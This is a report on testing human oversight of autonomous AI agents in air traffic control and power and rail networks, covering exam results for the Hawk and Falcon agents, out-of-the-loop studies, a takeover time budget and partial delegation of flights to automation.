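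The Hawk agent follows a decision tree based on expert interviews and training materials. The Falcon agent repeatedly adjusts the planned path of every aircraft, searching for safe and efficient routes.

| Agent and date of exam | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four areas |
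| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. Hawk also made short-term plans without always considering the wider traffic. Falcon delivered every aircraft correctly because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed constraint, but it tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly techniques the course teaches. After the developers revised Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, every aircraft reached its exit level. The developers had read detailed feedback on the first exam, and Hawk probably faced the same three exercises again, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

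The safety failures are the most instructive, because they occurred even though neither agent let two aircraft come too close. The instructors fault a controller who hasn't *ensured* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, a careful controller stops the climb 1,000 feet below until the two have passed. An agent that predicts a gap of eight miles and lets the aircraft climb through may be right every time in the exam, but the gap depends on the wind, the climb rate and the pilot's response. The assessor found that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe instruction, and that Falcon made the same kind of error in "multiple scenarios".

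In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an industry magazine interview, Richard Cannon of NATS gives another reason why one agent failed. The developers had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and this weakened its long-term planning. Cannon considers the design sound and blames a lack of processing power. Either way, testers need to run an agent at the speed of real traffic, because even an excellent plan may be useless to a controller if it takes five minutes to compute.

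Grades like these depend on who gives them, so Carvell and colleagues mixed recordings of human trainees and agents and had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This is far better than chance, but the instructors did not fully agree. They agreed about as well on agents as on people, which supports using them to judge both.

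Even a pass would be weak evidence about supervision. The instructors only had to look for errors, and they never had to take over the traffic. A controller who supervises an agent for months will rarely find an error but must act at once on any they do find. The exam was also short. An agent that passed three such exercises could still fail up to 63% of similar ones, by the formula for runs without a failure. The course is also only the first stage of a controller's training. A human trainee who can't cope can ask for help, but an agent may keep issuing instructions with no sign that anything is wrong.

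### What controllers made of the agents

Project Bluebird, the partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute that built both agents, has since asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk or Falcon manage a simulated sector. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes these sessions. The screen highlighted the other aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decision and, for Falcon, also showed the planned paths.

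The highlighting let controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. In another, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have sent back to its own route. Controllers found Falcon's complete plans useful but harder to interpret, because they had to take in the plans for many flights at once.

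Controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and one described becoming more negative with each repeated mistake. An agent can therefore be transparent and keep aircraft apart without earning a controller's trust. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not report the number of controllers or any scores. The controllers were observers with time to discuss what they saw, so the sessions do not show whether they would notice a fault while responsible for the traffic.

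Project Bluebird planned a shadow trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data and direct simulated copies of the aircraft while controllers handled the real ones. According to Karp and Iannotta, who interviewed the researchers for *Aerospace America*, the aim is to see how close an agent can come to working independently before the project turns to more realistic uses such as decision support. In an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and the Turing Institute called the results promising. The project does not appear to have published results from the shadow trial.

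### Instructions as the operator meant them

Once an agent performs well alone, testers can check whether it and the operator interpret instructions the same way. They can pause the simulation just before the agent acts and ask the operator to predict the action. If the operator told the agent to cut wind power "only as a last resort" and is surprised when it does so at noon, they interpret the phrase differently. The share of correct predictions shows how well the operator understands the agent.

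The test should include instructions that can't all be satisfied. For example, an operator might tell the agent to keep every line below 95% and to leave a certain substation alone. A line might then overload in a way that only switching at that substation would relieve. The agent could break either instruction or ask for help. Testers should find out which it does, and whether the operator expected it.

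*Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026) describes a rail dispatching method that restricts what the operator can change. Trains negotiate reservations for short periods ahead. Fixed rules settle conflicts between them and prevent any train from waiting forever. The dispatcher can inspect the reasons for a decision and adjust certain settings within set bounds, and the system records the changes. The method involves no learning, and the same inputs always produce the same decisions, so testers can replay a run exactly.

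In a pilot with five scenarios in the Flatland simulator, the baseline deadlocked every time. The negotiation method resolved all five, with or without the layer of adjustable settings. No dispatcher took part, and the researchers state that their evidence includes no user studies, real signalling or timetable constraints.

The pilot therefore shows that negotiation can prevent deadlocks, but not that a dispatcher can steer it well. Trains got through in every scenario without the adjustable settings, so the settings could not have improved reliability in these scenarios. The baseline was also designed as a stress test, which made it easy to beat. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

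When the researchers varied the setting that protects trains from endless waiting, fairness and efficiency traded off steadily against each other. A dispatcher might raise the protection to help a delayed regional train without realising how much this delays other trains. Testers could build on this result by giving dispatchers a goal, such as "no train waits more than ten minutes at a junction", and recording whether they choose a setting that achieves it and can predict the effect on total delay. They should also include an emergency in which the best setting lies outside the permitted bounds, because bounds that limit the damage from a bad choice can also stop a dispatcher from making a necessary one.

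### Faults after a long quiet period

An operator who takes no part in decisions gradually loses track of the situation and then needs time to catch up before acting. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Testers can't observe it in a session where something happens every five minutes.

A suitable test compares faults that come early with faults that come late. Each operator directs the AI in two two-hour sessions. The AI's data freezes after ten minutes in one session and after 100 minutes in the other, and half the operators get the early fault first. Some sessions should contain no fault, because operators who know that one is coming will watch for it. Only the first fault in a session counts, since it makes the operator more alert for the rest. Each detection time therefore takes two hours of an operator's time, and planners may be tempted to shorten the quiet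 period they set out to study.

NASA tested part of the problem in May 2015 with eight retired air traffic controllers. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* (Mercer, Gomez and colleagues) describes two of the conditions. In one, controllers both detected and resolved conflicts, much as they do today, and pressed a key when they spotted one. In the other, the radar screen hid all traffic until the automation found a conflict. It then showed every aircraft, with the two in conflict highlighted, and hid them again once the conflict was gone.

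Controllers who had detected the conflict themselves gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases, compared with 49% when the automation had detected it. Controllers who had been following the traffic sometimes waited so that one instruction would fit into a larger plan, but when the traffic had just appeared, they tended to "see and fix", resolving the conflict almost immediately with less thought for what came next.

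The difference in speed largely disappeared when Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* (2017), analysed only the hour-long runs and left out the 20-minute ones. The share of responses within 30 seconds was almost equal, at 53% with detection and 51% without. The average response was faster without detection, at 45 seconds instead of 68, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The researchers suggest that the more demanding manual work may have tired controllers in the longer runs.

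| Measure in the hour-long runs | Automation detects | Controller detects |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, current traffic (scale of 1 to 6) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Workload, 20% more traffic | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Correct answers about the situation, current traffic | 75% | 78% |
| Correct answers, 20% more traffic | 70% | 74% |
| Average time to a correct answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

Workload was clearly lower when the automation detected conflicts. Controllers answered questions about the traffic a second more slowly, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. De Rooij and colleagues cite the study as showing that controllers lose situation awareness when automation takes over detection, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

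The blank screen also affected the results. Aircraft labels could overlap when the traffic reappeared, and controllers may have had to tidy them before they could act. When a controller resolved a conflict by turning an aircraft off its route, the screen went blank again, which made it harder to see when to turn the aircraft back. A change of altitude didn't require this second step, so the display may have encouraged simpler solutions. The researchers did not intend the blank screen for real use.

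The experiment is decent evidence that people solve problems differently when they haven't been following the situation, but weak evidence that they are slower. It also didn't test whether controllers would notice that they needed to take over, because the automation told them exactly when and where to look. Controllers would not get that cue if their AI silently stopped working.

### The takeover budget

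Testers can treat the time between a fault and the resulting harm as a budget. Suppose that two aircraft will come too close 120 seconds after an agent fails. The controller takes 40 seconds to notice the failure, 50 to regain the picture and 20 to give an instruction that takes effect. That leaves 10 seconds:

120 − (40 + 50 + 20) = 10

Quiet hours mostly lengthen the first part, because the controller looks at the screen less often. Load lengthens the second. If a controller needs 2.5 seconds to check each aircraft, 20 aircraft take 50 seconds and 30 take 75. In this invented example, either change alone is enough to make the takeover fail:

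| Situation | Notice | Regain the picture | Act | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 40 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| After two quiet hours | 65 | 50 | 20 | −15 |
| Heavy traffic | 40 | 75 | 20 | −15 |
| Heavy traffic after two quiet hours | 65 | 75 | 20 | −40 |
| The same, with an immediate alarm | 10 | 75 | 20 | 15 |

The alarm helps most, but only with faults that the equipment can detect. It won't sound if the agent is confidently working from a wrong measurement.

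A positive average is also not enough. Suppose the three times vary independently, with standard deviations of 15, 12 and 5 seconds. Their total has a standard deviation of about 20 seconds (√(15² + 12² + 5²)). If the total follows a normal distribution with an average of 110 seconds, 31% of takeovers will take longer than 120 seconds. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the average would have to fall to about 58 seconds. Real response times usually have a long tail of very slow cases, so the average may need to be even lower.

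Fifty seconds may be too short for a controller to regain a picture of a whole sector, judging by figures from real control rooms. de Rooij and colleagues report that at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, a controller who relieves a colleague needs up to one or two minutes to form an initial picture, even with a briefing. The centre's last automatic alert comes two minutes before aircraft lose separation, so a controller who first learned of a failure from that alert could use all of that time working out what is going on. An earlier alert, up to six minutes ahead, would make the takeover much more realistic. The controller could also deal with the two conflicting aircraft before the rest of the sector, but this encourages the "see and fix" behaviour from the NASA study and may create the next conflict.

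Designers can give operators more time to take over, as well as help them act faster. Under the safety standard that Hawk and Falcon failed, each instruction must keep aircraft apart without a follow-up, so the traffic stays safe for a while after the agent stops. If the agent has instead let an aircraft climb towards another and plans to turn it in 90 seconds, a controller who takes over at that point has 90 seconds to act. On a grid, an agent that compares actions mainly over the next ten minutes, as the one by Krame Kadurha and colleagues does, may hand back a network with every line within its limits, but too late for the operator to use the slow remedies.

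A fallback test should include sudden failures, gradual failures in which the AI warns that it is reaching its limits, and takeovers that the operator starts. For each, testers record when the fault began, when the operator noticed it, when the operator first acted, and whether a working remedy was still available. The test should then continue for at least half an hour, because an operator who prevents the first overload may later undo a switching action that the AI took for a good reason. Testers can check for this risk by asking the operator, soon after the takeover, which of the AI's recent actions are still in force.

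Testers also need to check that only one party is in control. An operator might switch a line while the agent, which hasn't registered the takeover, switches it back. Returning control in stages can make the takeover less abrupt, for example by letting the agent keep managing voltage while the operator handles the overloaded line. But the operator then has to remember who controls what, so the screen must show this and testers should ask the operator about it. Operators may also lose some skill once they stop working without the AI, so testers can learn little from a takeover in the first month about how one would go after two years.

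### Delegating only some flights

de Rooij and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht centre, propose to avoid much of the problem by giving the automation only some of the flights. It would start with "basic" flights, which need little attention, and the controller would direct the rest. Controllers would stay in practice and keep a partial picture of the sector. They would remain responsible for every flight and could take any of them back at any time.

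Choosing which flights to delegate is difficult. A similar idea from the 1990s was to set aside flights that needed no action, but this saved little work because controllers already paid those flights little attention. Delegating flights that do need instructions would save more work, but also take away more of the work that keeps controllers involved.

It also creates *mixed conflicts*, in which the automation directs one aircraft and the controller the other. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs. If the automation directs ten of them, 100 pairs are mixed, and the automation and the controller each have 45 pairs to themselves. If the automation directs only four, 64 pairs are mixed. Most pairs never come near each other, and a good choice of basic flights would avoid many conflicts, but a test can't treat mixed conflicts as exceptions.

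The researchers describe several ways to resolve a mixed conflict. The controller can solve it alone or delegate the second flight to the automation too. The automation can propose a solution, subject to the controller's approval or veto. It should need approval to move an aircraft that the controller directs. It can also steer its own aircraft out of the way, which saves the controller work but may produce a worse route because only one of the two aircraft moves.

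In an earlier simulation, six controllers could delegate individual flights and take them back. They accepted the arrangement, but they delegated different flights from those the researchers had expected and seemed to pay less attention to the delegated ones. A controller could therefore be surprised by a conflict between a delegated flight and one they were still handling. Six people are too few to show how often this would happen.

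For a follow-up, the researchers planned to show controllers static traffic scenes with up to five aircraft. After a controller had solved any conflicts, one or more computer-directed flights would appear, and the controller would have to adapt the plan without moving those flights. The time this took would indicate how long a controller needs to add a forgotten flight to their mental picture of the traffic. The test should overestimate the delay, since a real controller would normally have seen the flight before.

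The Maastricht centre is developing a similar system, ARGOS, which EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents as the centre's vision of its next air traffic control system. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, sums up the approach as leaving "the routine work to the machine". EUROCONTROL was still seeking a programmer for the ARGOS interface in May 2026 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). A test of partial delegation would have to show that controllers can do the challenging work well without the routine work around it, as the approach assumes.

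Staffing also affects the return to human control. Controllers in Maastricht work in pairs, and the second controller can flag a possible conflict for the first. *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents a virtual partner from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), meant to let one controller work alone, and reports validation exercises with European controllers. A test of such a system should include a failure of the virtual partner, because the controller then loses the automation and has no colleague to notice what they have missed.

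### AI4REALNET's campaigns

As with co-learning, AI4REALNET has not yet published campaign results on how operators direct an autonomous AI. The public reports listed on CORDIS cover the project's framework, use cases and plans. CORDIS reports that by September 2025 the project had built systems in which several agents negotiate under human supervision, and had defined the human director's role. CORDIS gives no detection times, takeover times or error rates for people in that role.

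The most concrete figure on autonomy connected with the project is a competition result of 189 completed scenarios out of 208, with no operator taking part. The 19 scenarios that ended early would be a good starting point for a test with people. Testers could replay each one until ten minutes before it ended, hand control to a grid operator, and count how many the operator can keep from ending early.
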